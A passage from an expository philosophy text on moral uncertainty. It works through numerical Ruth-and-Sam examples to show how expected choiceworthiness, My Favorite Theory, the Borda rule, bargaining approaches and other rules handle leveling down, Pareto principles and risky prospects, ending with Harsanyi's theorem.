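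Adding C changes the ranking of A and B. The standard deviations become about 6.80 for the egalitarian scores and 2.49 for the utilitarian scores, so k falls to about 0.37 and the threshold rises to about 0.58. A person with a credence of 0.55 in egalitarianism would rank B above A without C, but A above B once C is available, even though Ruth's and Sam's welfare in A and B hasn't changed. Equalizing the range between the best and worst scores, as the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed, gives a similar result, with the threshold rising from 1/2 to about 0.57 when C is added.

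This sensitivity is hard to avoid. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about the same research, the only rescaling methods that respect agreement among theories and ignore irrelevant alternatives are those in which one theory alone determines the result. A related problem arises if C comes in two versions that differ in no morally relevant way, because counting both raises the threshold to about 0.60. MacAskill and colleagues solve this problem by giving each option a size, so that splitting C also splits its size and leaves the variance unchanged.

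A hedger could also compute the variance over all the choices they might face, not only the options at hand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this broad version because the narrow one can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices, and cannot treat one choice as more important for a theory than another. MacAskill and Ord, who are among those colleagues, tentatively prefer the narrow version in their 2020 book with Bykvist, partly because nobody can estimate how scores vary over every conceivable option.

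In the broad version, the threshold depends on the welfare levels the hedger expected. If the hedger expected Ruth's and Sam's welfare to fall independently between 0 and 10, with every level equally likely, k would be 1/2 and the threshold would be 1/2, with or without C. If the hedger expected the two welfare levels always to be close together, k would be near 1 and the threshold would be near 1/3.

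### Whether the theories can be compared at all

Some philosophers think that no exchange rate is correct. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list James Hudson, Edward Gracely, Gustafsson and Olle Torpman as holding that comparisons between theories are never possible, and John Broome as holding that they almost never are. One argument for this view starts from the idea that a moral theory is only a ranking of options and of gambles over them. Such a ranking fixes the ratios between differences in a theory's scores but not the unit. Multiplying every egalitarian score by 4 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking does not determine whether k should be 1 or 1/4.

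MacAskill and colleagues reply that people make such comparisons all the time. It makes sense, for example, to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. They argue that a theory also includes an account of why options are good or bad, which can affect how much is at stake. They reject variance as an account of how theories really compare, and recommend it only for theories that can't be compared. Tarsney argues more modestly that even if some pairs of theories can't be compared, that is no reason to stop hedging between pairs that can.

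If the skeptics are right about egalitarianism and utilitarianism, it makes no sense to ask whether someone's credence is above 1/3. But if some positive value of k is correct and λ is above its own threshold, the mixture begins to favor leveling down at some credence below 1, and the value of k affects only how high that credence is.

A second skeptical argument is that natural ways of comparing value across theories let one theory outweigh another even when we have very little credence in it. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, a hedger should favor the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916 percent confident that only the average matters, which Hedden thinks is crazy.

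The theory that sums the gaps between people can outweigh utilitarianism in the same way. In a population of 8 billion, with λ = 3 and k = 1, the threshold credence is about 1 in 24 billion, so someone with a one-in-a-billion credence in the theory would favor lowering the welfare of the best-off person on Earth.

MacAskill and colleagues do not treat swamping as an objection to a comparison between theories. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation of expected value, but this was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad. They regard tiny probabilities of enormous stakes as a problem for decision theory in general. A hedger who accepts this reply must either accept the verdict about the best-off person or find another reason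 to reject the sum of gaps as a measure of inequality. If the theory divides the sum by n, the threshold stays near 1/3 even with 8 billion people.

### Prioritarian and sufficientarian partners

Utilitarians count each unit of Ruth's welfare at full value, however well off she is. Prioritarians and sufficientarians do not, so they offer less resistance to leveling down. Let L be the loss in the welfarist theory's score when A becomes B, and G the gain in the egalitarian theory's score. The mixture ranks B above A when

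p > L/(L + kG)

With λ = 3, G is 12. For a utilitarian L is 6, which gives 1/3 again when k is 1.

For the other theories, the threshold depends on how the scores are scaled. When Sam's welfare rises from 4 to 5, its square root rises by only about 0.25, whereas welfare itself rises by 1. The table therefore gives two thresholds for each partner. The first uses the unadjusted scores. The second rescales each welfarist theory so that a very small loss to Sam at a welfare level of 4 lowers the score by as much as it does under utilitarianism. The sufficientarian scores use only the first stage of the rule, with g(w) = w.

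| Welfarist partner | Loss from A to B | Threshold for p | Loss after rescaling | Threshold after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 33% | 6 | 33% |
| Prioritarian, g = √w | 1.16 | 9% | 4.65 | 28% |
| Prioritarian, g = −1/w | 0.15 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 17% |
| Sufficientarian, t = 5 | 1 | 8% | 1 | 8% |
| Sufficientarian, t = 4 | 0 | any positive p | 0 | any positive p |

Rescaling changes the prioritarian thresholds a great deal, but both remain below the utilitarian one. A theory that gives more priority to the worse off gives less weight to Ruth's loss, so it takes less credence in egalitarianism to outweigh that loss.

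For a prioritarian partner, the threshold also depends on how well off the best-off person is. A small loss to someone at welfare level u lowers the square root of u by 1/(2√u) per unit. With two people, λ = 3, k = 1 and p = 0.1, the mixture favors the loss when

0.1 × 2 > 0.9 × 1/(2√u)

which holds when u is above about 5.06. A hedger who is 90 percent confident in this prioritarian theory would therefore rank lowering Ruth from 10 to about 5 as an improvement. They would rank stopping there above lowering her all the way to 4, because the last unit is worth more to a prioritarian than the units before it. With a utilitarian partner and the same credence, every loss to Ruth makes the combined score worse.

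The figure of 5 depends on the scale, and MacAskill and colleagues use the same square-root function to show how hard it is to find the right one. In their example, Annie and Betty will each live nine more years if they receive a drug, and both a utilitarian and a prioritarian think that saving both is twice as good as saving one. If we take this agreement as a reason to give saving one the same value on both theories, the exchange rate between the theories depends on how old the women are. If they are 16, saving one is worth 9 to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian (√25 − √16), so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, the prioritarian value is only about 0.5, so one prioritarian unit equals about 18 utilitarian units.

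After the rescaling in the table, a hedger with p = 0.1 would favor losses to the top person only above a welfare level of 81, and so would not favor a loss to Ruth. Rescaling can move this level but not remove it. The slope of the square root falls toward zero as welfare rises, so for any positive credence in the egalitarian theory, the mixture favors losses above some level. A prioritarian function whose slope never falls below some minimum would prevent this for small enough credences.

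Combining the egalitarian theory with a sufficientarian one does not prevent leveling down above the sufficientarian threshold t, where welfare only breaks ties. When t is 4, A and B tie at the first stage, so the sufficientarian theory adds nothing to the difference between their combined scores, and the egalitarian theory determines the ranking however small its credence. The tie-breaking second stage cannot be included in the sum, because with any fixed positive weight, a large enough gain above the threshold would outweigh a loss below it, which the theory rules out. If a revised theory allowed this and counted welfare above t at, say, 1 percent of its normal value, then with k = 1 the mixture would favor lowering Ruth once p exceeded about 0.5 percent.

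When t is 5, any positive credence in the egalitarian theory is enough to favor lowering Ruth from 10 to 5, but lowering her from 5 to 4 requires a credence above 1/3, as it would if the other theory were utilitarianism.

### Why hedging favors the worse off, and where the argument stops

MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty should make us favor the worse off. We should have some credence in views, such as prioritarianism and egalitarianism, on which a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, but almost none in the opposite view, which they think no reasonable moral position implies. So even a person who is fairly confident in utilitarianism should give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2019), a journal version of the argument, describes this implication for egalitarianism as new to the literature.

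Suppose we have one unit of welfare to give to either Ruth or Sam. Giving it to Sam produces (10, 5), and giving it to Ruth produces (11, 4). Total welfare is 15 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. The outcomes score 0 and −6 on the egalitarian theory with λ = 3, and about 5.40 and 5.32 on the square-root prioritarian theory. Sam should get the unit whatever the credences and exchange rates, because that is better on two theories and worse on none.

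The premise about reasonable views has at least one possible exception, because someone who cared only about how many people reach a threshold of 11 would give the unit to Ruth. The exception would not trouble a hedger with very little credence in such a view, but the hedger would then need to weigh credences and stakes after all.

The argument does not apply when only Ruth can have the benefit, as in a choice between (11, 4) and (10, 4). The utilitarian and prioritarian theories favor letting Ruth have the extra unit and the egalitarian theory with λ = 3 opposes it, so the combined ranking depends on p and k. Uncertainty between the theories does not imply that strong pluralism deserves no credence. A critic who says that no reasonable view opposes a gain that harms nobody is making a claim about egalitarianism itself, which amounts to giving strong pluralism no credence.

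MacAskill and colleagues warn about a similar gap in philosophers' argument that avoiding meat is the safe choice under moral uncertainty because no moral view forbids it. Buying meat causes farmers to raise more animals, and if those animals have good lives, some forms of utilitarianism may count it as wrong not to buy the meat. Once a plausible view opposes avoiding meat, the conclusion depends on credences and exchange rates.

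For two people with k = 1, an extra unit adds 1 + pλ to the combined score if it goes to Sam and 1 − pλ if it goes to Ruth. With λ = 3 and p = 0.1, these values are 1.3 and 0.7, so the hedger gives Sam's benefits almost twice the weight of Ruth's. As p rises, Sam's weight grows and Ruth's shrinks, reaching zero at p = 1/3 and becoming negative beyond that. The same term, pλ, therefore produces both the extra concern for Sam that seems attractive at low credences and the preference for leveling Ruth down at higher ones.

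### From a ranking to a choice

A hedger can rank B above A and still choose another option. C scores 12 on both the egalitarian and the utilitarian theory, and B scores 8 on both, so C ranks above B for any p and k. When all three options are available and k is 1, the hedger chooses A if p is below 1/9 and C if p is above 1/9. At p = 0.5, the hedger violates the strong Pareto principle by ranking B above A, but chooses C, which ranks above both.

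Something like C is available whenever part of what Ruth loses can reach Sam. Suppose a fraction f of each unit taken from Ruth gets to Sam. Taking 6/(1 + f) units makes the two equally well off, at a level of

4 + 6f/(1 + f)

This gives C when f = 1/2. The level is higher than 4 for any f above zero, so Ruth and Sam are both better off than in B, and both theories rank the transfer above leveling down.

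This keeps the hedger from choosing B, but not from making choices that are nearly as wasteful. If only 1 percent of what Ruth loses reaches Sam, the transfer produces about (4.06, 4.06). At p = 0.5 the hedger prefers this outcome to A, by about 8.1 to 5. Ruth loses 5.94 units and Sam gains only 0.06, but the Pareto principles don't apply to the comparison because Sam gains something.

The ranking also applies to events that nobody chooses. A hedger with p = 0.5 must regard a natural disaster that turns A into B as a change for the better overall, even if they would never have to choose between the two. In some choices, Ruth's advantage can't be transferred to Sam, as with sight in Parfit's example if no transplant is possible. A and B may then be the only options, and a hedger whose credence is above the threshold would choose B.

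## Votes, bargaining and other rules for combining theories

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires an exchange rate between egalitarianism and utilitarianism, and some philosophers think there isn't one. Several other rules don't need one. Some use only each theory's ranking of the options, and others imagine a negotiation between representatives of the theories.

Unless stated otherwise, the person in the examples below divides their credence between utilitarianism and an egalitarian theory with λ = 3. The egalitarian theory ranks C (6, 6) first, then B (4, 4), then A (10, 4). Utilitarianism ranks A first, then C, then B.

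### Following the most probable theory

My Favorite Theory is the rule that a person should follow the theory in which they have the most credence. If p is above 1/2, they adopt the egalitarian ranking, which puts B above A. They then level Ruth down if A and B are the only options, and choose C if it is available. If p is below 1/2, they choose A whether or not C is available.

Following one's favorite theory ignores how much is at stake. When λ is 1.01, the egalitarian theory barely favors B, so someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness with k = 1 would need a credence of about 99 percent in egalitarianism to favor B, while someone who follows their favorite theory needs just over 50 percent.

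The verdict also depends on what counts as a single theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. She must choose between a distribution with a larger total and a more equal one with a slightly smaller total. Every version of prioritarianism favors the more equal distribution, but the rule requires her to choose the larger total because utilitarianism is the single theory in which she has the most credence.

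This problem especially affects egalitarians because, as Parfit observed, no principle fixes the weight of equality. If someone has 10 percent credence in utilitarianism and 90 percent in strong pluralism, spread evenly over ten values of λ above 1, each version of pluralism gets only 9 percent and the rule favors A. The rule can also err in favor of B. If someone has 40 percent credence in one egalitarian theory, 30 percent in utilitarianism and 30 percent in prioritarianism, the rule favors B, although 60 percent of the person's credence is in theories that rank A higher.

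A variant called My Favorite Option avoids this by choosing the option most likely to be right. Between A and B, it chooses B when the theories that favor B together have more than half the credence. When C is available, it never chooses B, because B is not best on any of these theories.

Gustafsson once defended a version of My Favorite Theory with Olle Torpman, and thought its bias against finely divided theories might be justified because having to pick an arbitrary number counts against a theory. But in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) rejects the rule because it can require a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the person finds plausible.

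Gustafsson's case uses abstract values, but it also works with A, B and C. With λ set to 1.1, the egalitarian scores are 7.4 for A, 8 for B and 12 for C. A person has credence 1/2 in each theory and knows that a new argument will raise one credence to 0.6. If the argument supports utilitarianism, they will have to choose between A and C. If it supports egalitarianism, they will have to choose between A and B. Under My Favorite Theory, they should choose A in the first situation and B in the second.

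If we assume utilitarianism is true, we evaluate this plan by giving a weight of 0.6 to the case in which the argument supports utilitarianism and 0.4 to the other case. If we assume egalitarianism is true, we reverse the weights.

| Plan | Expected score if utilitarianism is true | Expected score if egalitarianism is true |
|---|---|---|
| A over C, B over A (favorite theory) | 11.6 | 7.76 |
| C over A, A over B | 12.8 | 9.24 |

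The opposite plan is better according to both theories. The argument uses no exchange rate between the theories, because each column uses only one theory's scores. The available options depend on which argument turns up, which may seem odd, but Gustafsson gives a more complex case without that feature.

A person could avoid the worse plan by choosing a plan in advance and sticking to it, but Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring moral evidence that arrives later. The problem also affects rules other than My Favorite Theory. If two theories rank two options oppositely and there is no exchange rate between the theories, a person can compare only the theories' probabilities. Any rule that uses no exchange rate and depends only on the current options will therefore follow the more probable theory. Gustafsson extends the criticism to My Favorite Option, the Borda rule and variance normalization.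 Maximizing expected choiceworthiness with k = 1 recommends the better plan here.

### Scoring options by rank

The Borda rule, a voting method, gives an option one point for every option a theory ranks below it and subtracts one for every option the theory ranks above it. The person multiplies each theory's score by their credence in that theory and adds the results.

With only A and B, the egalitarian theory gives B a score of 1 and A a score of −1, and utilitarianism does the reverse. B therefore ranks higher when p is above 1/2. Adding C changes the scores:

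| Option | Egalitarian points | Utilitarian points | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2 | 2 − 4p |
| B | 0 | −2 | 2p − 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2p |

B now outranks A only when p is above 2/3, because C comes between them in the utilitarian ranking and widens the distance. A person with p = 0.6 would level Ruth down if A and B were the only options, but would rank A above B once C was available. They would choose C, which has the highest total whenever p is above 1/3.

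An extra option can also help B. If (9, 6) replaces C, it scores 6 on the egalitarian theory, between B and A, and 15 on utilitarianism, above both. B's Borda score then exceeds A's when p is above 1/3. When p is above 2/3, the Borda rule chooses B, although (9, 6) is better for both Ruth and Sam, because the egalitarian theory also ranks B above (9, 6).

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule only for theories that rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. It could therefore suit an egalitarian who can rank outcomes but can't put a number on λ. They prefer it to voting methods that always choose an option if it beats every other in credence-weighted pairwise comparisons. With these two theories, such a method gives the same results as My Favorite Theory, so C has no effect on the ranking of A and B. With more theories, though, raising one's credence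 in a theory can sometimes make any such method switch to an option which that theory ranks lower. Under the Borda rule, extra credence in a theory that ranks B above A can never move B from above A to below it.

### Bargaining and the disagreement point

Voting methods that use only rankings discard information about how much each theory has at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, keep some of this information without an exchange rate. They imagine that a representative of each theory negotiates over what to do, and apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. For two theories, the person chooses the option, or lottery over options, that maximizes

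(V(x) − V(d))ᵖ · (W(x) − W(d))¹⁻ᵖ

where d is the disagreement point, meaning what happens if the representatives fail to agree. They consider only agreements that neither regards as worse than d. Multiplying every egalitarian score by 4 multiplies this product by the same amount for every x, so the choice stays the same.

Since no negotiation really takes place, there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several disagreement points. One gives each theory the lowest score it assigns to any available option. Another is a lottery in which each theory's favorite option wins with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. A third is doing nothing. The results for Ruth and Sam differ a great deal:

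| Disagreement point | Only A and B available | A, B and C available |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory's lowest score | B with probability p, otherwise A | C if p is at least 1/3; below that, C with probability 3p, otherwise A |
| Lottery over favorites | B with probability p, otherwise A | C with probability p, otherwise A |
| Doing nothing, which leaves A | A | A |
| Doing nothing, which leaves B | B | C if p is at least 1/9; below that, C with a probability above 3/4, otherwise A |

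The bargainers never choose B when C is available, because C is better on both theories, but B can still affect the result. If the disagreement point is each theory's lowest score among the available options, the solution gives C probability p when only A and C are available. Adding B triples that probability, to a maximum of 1, because the utilitarian representative then has more to lose if negotiations fail.

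With only A and B, the last row gives the egalitarian representative a veto. If Ruth and Sam are already at (4, 4), no agreement can raise Ruth to 10, even if p is only 1 percent. Someone who thinks utilitarianism is almost certainly true should find this hard to accept.

In an earlier version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the published version (2024), they say that which is better is an open question.

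### Giving each theory a share of the resources

The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022) proposes a less arbitrary disagreement point. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. If the representatives don't reach an agreement, each spends their own share. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a similar view, Moral Marketplace Theory. In one of their examples, Jane is torn between a theory that favors deworming charities and one that favors local soup kitchens. Neither representative would gain from a deal, so on this view Jane should divide her money in proportion to her credences.

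Suppose Ruth and Sam both start at welfare 4, and the person has six units of a resource to distribute. Each unit raises Ruth's welfare by 1 and cannot help Sam. Under the property rights approach, the utilitarian representative gives their units to Ruth and the egalitarian representative throws theirs away. Ruth ends up at 10 − 6p, where p is the credence in egalitarianism, so she ends up at 9.4 if p is 0.1. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, My Favorite Theory and the Borda rule level Ruth down only when p is above some threshold, but the property rights approach wastes part of her benefit whenever p is positive.

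If Sam can gain half a unit of welfare from each unit of the resource, the egalitarian representative gives their share to Sam instead. The result is (7, 5.5) at p = 1/2 and C at p = 2/3.

When options can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in their theory, and the winner decides. With only A and B, this gives B a probability of p. In a version without randomization, the person chooses whichever option would be most likely to win the lottery, so they choose B when p is above 1/2. The three philosophers disagree about which version is better. One finds randomizing plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive."

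Both versions limit the influence of improbable theories. Under expected choiceworthiness, a one-in-a-billion credence in the theory that sums gaps was enough to favor making the best-off person on Earth worse off. The lottery gives that option a one-in-a-billion chance of being chosen, and the version without randomization rejects it.

### What a deal would look like

Representatives of two theories can make a deal only if each can concede something that matters more to the other. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, without a deal, half of Jane's money would go to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the effects would cancel out. The representatives agree to give it all to a malaria charity, which is second best according to both theories.

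A utilitarian and an egalitarian can make a deal over Ruth and Sam if they face two decisions at once. Both decisions start from A. The first is whether to take 2 units from Ruth with no benefit to Sam, and the second is whether to take 2 units from Ruth and give Sam 1.

| Outcome | Utilitarian score | Egalitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change: (10, 4) | 14 | −4 |
| Transfer only: (8, 5) | 13 | 4 |
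| Leveling down only: (8, 4) | 12 | 0 |
| Both changes: (6, 5) | 11 | 8 |

If p is 1/2 and the representatives do not agree, a lottery chooses between (10, 4) and (6, 5), with expected scores of 12.5 for the utilitarian and 2 for the egalitarian. Both representatives would rather have (8, 5) for certain, which is also the Nash solution. The utilitarian accepts the transfer in exchange for the egalitarian giving up leveling down. Both gain because the transfer adds 8 to the egalitarian score for each unit of total welfare lost, whereas leveling down adds 2.

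If the representatives negotiate over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade, and leveling down has an even chance of winning. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this sensitivity to how decisions are grouped the problem of small worlds. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a single negotiation should cover every plan a person can decide on now. That favors the deal when the person faces both decisions together, but does not help someone who encounters the second only after making the first.

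Because the bargaining is between theories, not people, a deal can be efficient for the theories but inefficient for the people. An agreement is efficient for the theories if no alternative is better on one of them and at least as good on the other. When only Ruth can benefit, every outcome from (4, 4) to (10, 4) meets this condition, because any increase in her welfare raises the utilitarian score and lowers the egalitarian one. Of these outcomes, only (10, 4) is efficient for Ruth and Sam, because the others leave Ruth worse off without benefiting Sam.

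A deal can even make leveling down certain when it would otherwise have been left to chance. Suppose the egalitarian bargains with a prioritarian who adds the square roots of welfare levels. If p is 1/2, a lottery between A and B has an expected egalitarian score of 2 and an expected prioritarian score of about 4.58. Lowering Ruth to 6.9 with certainty gives scores of 2.2 and about 4.63. Both representatives would therefore accept this deal, and Ruth would lose 3.1 units with no benefit to Sam.

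### Valuing options by suppositional desire

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, keeps the weighted average but changes what goes into it. A person asks how much they would desire an option on the supposition that a theory is true, not how much value the theory assigns to it:

ED(x) = d(x | T₁) · P(T₁) + d(x | T₂) · P(T₂) + …

Here P(T) is the person's credence in theory T. The desires can reflect self-interest and other concerns as well as morality. Makins argues that decision theory is a guide to pursuing one's own ends, and that caring about things other than morality isn't irrational in this sense.

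Say that, supposing utilitarianism is true, a person values A at 14 and B at 8, matching the utilitarian scores. Supposing egalitarianism is true, they desire B only slightly more than A, valuing B at 8 and A at 7. B then ranks higher when p, the probability they give egalitarianism, is above 6/7. If their desires also matched the egalitarian scores, the threshold would be 1/3. If they would not desire B more than A even supposing egalitarianism is true, they never favor leveling down.

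All the desires belong to one person, so Makins only has to compare how strong they are under different suppositions, and needs no exchange rate between theories. The philosopher Richard Bradley thinks such comparisons are confused, because a supposition is a standpoint for evaluation and not part of what one evaluates. Makins replies that we make such comparisons easily, as when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

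This proposal helps someone who already knows how strongly they would care about equality if egalitarianism were true. It gives less guidance to a conscientious person who wants to know how strongly they should care, since they would have to settle something like the exchange rate before forming the desire. It also doesn't guarantee theory unanimity. Both theories rank C above B, but a person who disliked Ruth and Sam might desire B more whichever theory they supposed to be true. Makins would say that this person is open to moral criticism but not irrational.

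### Credences that vary with the context

The firefighting robot of Szabo and Modgil lowers its credence in a theory for options that the theory cannot evaluate reliably. Their definitions make this precise. A credence profile assigns a separate set of credences to each option. A contextual feature g gives each pairing of an option with a theory a number above 0 and no greater than 1, with lower numbers for less reliable evaluations. One way to adjust the original credence c(T) is to multiply it by all the features:

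cₓ(T) = α · g₁(x, T) · … · gₘ(x, T) · c(T)

The factor α makes the credences for option x add up to 1. A more cautious method replaces the product with the smallest of the features and the original credence, so a high value for one feature cannot make up for a low value for another.

To prove that these methods can violate theory unanimity, they first show that, whatever the starting credences, every credence profile results from some choice of features. Suppose every theory ranks y above x, but one theory scores x higher than another scores y. Some choice of features then puts almost all the credence for x on the first theory and almost all the credence for y on the second. This gives x the higher expected choiceworthiness, although no theory ranks it higher.

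In their example, the robot divides its credence between act utilitarianism, which evaluates each action by its consequences, and a two-level theory, which follows moral rules where they exist and calculates consequences elsewhere. Both theories favor saving the insulin over saving the patient, act utilitarianism by 1 to 0 and the two-level theory by 4 to 3. The robot has little computing power, so every evaluation that depends on calculation gets a feature value of 0.1. The two-level theory evaluates saving the patient by a rule, so that evaluation gets a value of 1.

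| Option | Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | Adjusted credence in the two-level theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the insulin | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 |
| Save the patient | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this with admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, a well-known case of Simpson's paradox. Men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, but the university found that women had the higher admission rate in each department. More women had applied to departments that admitted few applicants. Theories correspond to departments, and credences that vary by option correspond to the different proportions of men and women applying to each department.

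The comparison explains how the reversal arises, but doesn't show that the robot should accept it. At Berkeley, the departmental figures reflected more accurately how departments treated women, and the pooled figure was misleading. By analogy, one might trust the theories where they agree and distrust the combined score.

The proof also depends on where each theory's scale has its zero, because it compares one theory's score for x with another theory's score for y. Subtracting 3 from every utilitarian score lowers all the combined scores equally if credences are fixed, but it can change the ranking if credences vary by option. The person whose credence in egalitarianism was 0.9 for A but 0.5 for (9, 4) ranked (9, 4) higher. After the subtraction, they rank A higher, by 11 to 10.25, although utilitarianism's implications for the two outcomes have not changed.

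The robot's choice violates the principle of respecting agreement among theories, but it doesn't violate a Pareto principle for persons. The Pareto principles don't apply because saving the patient is better for the patient, while saving the insulin may be better for people with diabetes. My Favorite Theory can respect agreement among theories in a single choice yet violate a Pareto principle for persons by leveling Ruth down. Ranking (9, 4) above A violates both kinds of principle.

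The table compares the rules for a person with some credence in a strong pluralist egalitarian theory.

| Rule | Needs an exchange rate? | Theory unanimity | Pareto for persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness with fixed credences | Yes | Satisfied | Fails above a threshold, which is p = 1/3 for λ = 3 and k = 1 |
| My Favorite Theory | No | Satisfied in a single choice, but not always across a plan | Fails when the favorite theory violates it |
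| Borda rule | No | Satisfied in a single choice, but not always across a plan | Fails for A and B when p is above 1/2, or 2/3 if C is available |
| Nash bargaining | No | Satisfied within one negotiation | Can fail at any positive p, depending on the disagreement point |
| Property rights | No | Satisfied within one negotiation | Fails at any positive p if the resource is divisible and only Ruth can benefit |
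| Suppositional desire | No, but strengths of desire must be comparable | Depends on the person's desires | Depends on the person's desires |
| Credences that vary by option | Yes, and a common zero | Can fail | Can fail even if every theory satisfies it |

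## Choices between risky prospects

So far, each option has fixed Ruth's and Sam's welfare with certainty. In most real choices, an option is a prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A further Pareto principle applies to prospects, and a hedger can violate it at a much lower credence in egalitarianism than leveling down requires.

A person's expected welfare in a prospect is the probability-weighted average of their welfare across its possible outcomes. According to the ex ante Pareto principle, a prospect is better than another if it gives everyone higher expected welfare. "Ex ante" means before the uncertainty is resolved. The strong and weak principles discussed so far are ex post, because they compare final outcomes. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the corresponding ways to evaluate a risky policy. One can ask whether each person's prospect improves,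 or apply the Pareto principle to final outcomes and then rank the prospects with a decision theory.

### A coin toss against a sure outcome

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether Ruth and Sam have welfare levels of (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the alternative is (4, 4) for certain. The toss gives each of them an expected welfare of 5, so the ex ante Pareto principle implies that the toss is better.

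Assume for now that each theory scores a prospect by the expected score of its final outcomes. With λ = 3 and k = 1, the scores are:

| Prospect | Utilitarian score | Egalitarian score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 10 | −20 | 10 − 30p |
| (4, 4) for certain | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The sure outcome ranks higher when p is above 1/15, or about 7 percent. Leveling Ruth down from A to B required a credence above 1/3. The threshold is lower here because choosing the sure outcome removes a gap of 10 and lowers total welfare by 2 units, whereas leveling down narrows the gap by only one unit for each unit of welfare lost.

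The same ratio holds in larger groups. Suppose a lottery gives 50 units to one of ten people, chosen at random, and nothing to the rest. Each person's expected payoff is 5 units. The hedger ranks a guaranteed 4 units for everyone above the lottery when p exceeds 1/135, but favors leveling down the best-off of ten people only when p exceeds 1/27.

These thresholds depend on how much expected welfare the sure outcome sacrifices. If Ruth and Sam would each get s for certain, the hedger ranks that above the coin toss when

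s > 5 − 15p

With p at 1 percent, a sure 4.9 for each person ranks above the toss. For any positive credence in the egalitarian theory, some sure outcome ranks above the toss even though it is worse for both people in expectation.

A hedger who has ruled out every theory that favors leveling down can still violate the ex ante Pareto principle, because the egalitarian theory doesn't have to be a strong pluralist one. With λ = 0.5, the egalitarian theory never favors leveling down in two-person cases, but it gives the toss a score of 5 and the sure outcome a score of 8.

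### Why prioritarians and sufficientarians also choose the sure outcome

A prioritarian who adds the square roots of people's final welfare levels values the toss at √10 + √0, or about 3.16, and the sure outcome at 2√4, or 4. This prioritarian would choose the sure outcome whenever it gave each person more than 2.5. A sufficientarian with a threshold of 5 also favors the sure outcome, by 8 to 5 at the first stage. Neither theory ever ranks leveling down as an improvement. Of the three welfarist theories, only utilitarianism satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle when the theories are applied to final outcomes.

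A person with no credence in egalitarianism can therefore violate the principle too. If they divide their credence between utilitarianism and the square-root theory, they choose the sure outcome when their credence in the square-root theory is above about 70 percent. If they rescale that theory so that a small loss to someone at a welfare level of 4 counts the same on both theories, the threshold is about 37 percent.

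Small credences in different theories can also combine to change a choice. Take someone with 75 percent credence in utilitarianism, 20 percent in the rescaled prioritarian theory and 5 percent in the egalitarian theory with λ = 3. The utilitarian term favors the toss by 1.5. The egalitarian term favors the sure outcome by 1.4 and the prioritarian term by about 0.67, so the person chooses the sure outcome. If they moved their credence in either of those two theories to utilitarianism, they would choose the toss.

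### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that this pattern is general. His theorem assumes that each person's ranking of prospects and the overall ranking obey expected utility theory. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* defines Independence, one axiom of that theory, as the requirement that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both does not change which is better. The theorem also assumes that if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall.

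Harsanyi concluded that the overall value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. If the ranking is also impartial between people, the weights are equal and the result is a form of utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this applies only when the same people exist in every outcome being compared.

The central idea can be shown with Ruth and Sam. Write v for the overall value of an outcome.

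1. Compare the coin toss with (5, 5) for certain. Each person expects 5 either way, so each prospect is at least as good as the other for everyone. The two are equally good overall.
2. By expected utility theory, the value of the toss is the average of v(10, 0) and v(0, 10).
3. By impartiality, v(10, 0) equals v(0, 10), so both equal v(5, 5).

The same steps apply to any two welfare levels, so an unequal distribution is exactly as good as an equal one with the same total. This rules out counting inequality as bad or giving extra concern to the worse off. Although the premises are about risk, the conclusion also applies to choices without uncertainty.

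A hedger who ranks outcomes by T − pλD and prospects by the expected value of that score is impartial and obeys expected utility theory. Such a hedger must violate the ex ante Pareto principle in some cases unless pλ is zero. Lowering p makes the violations smaller but does not eliminate them.

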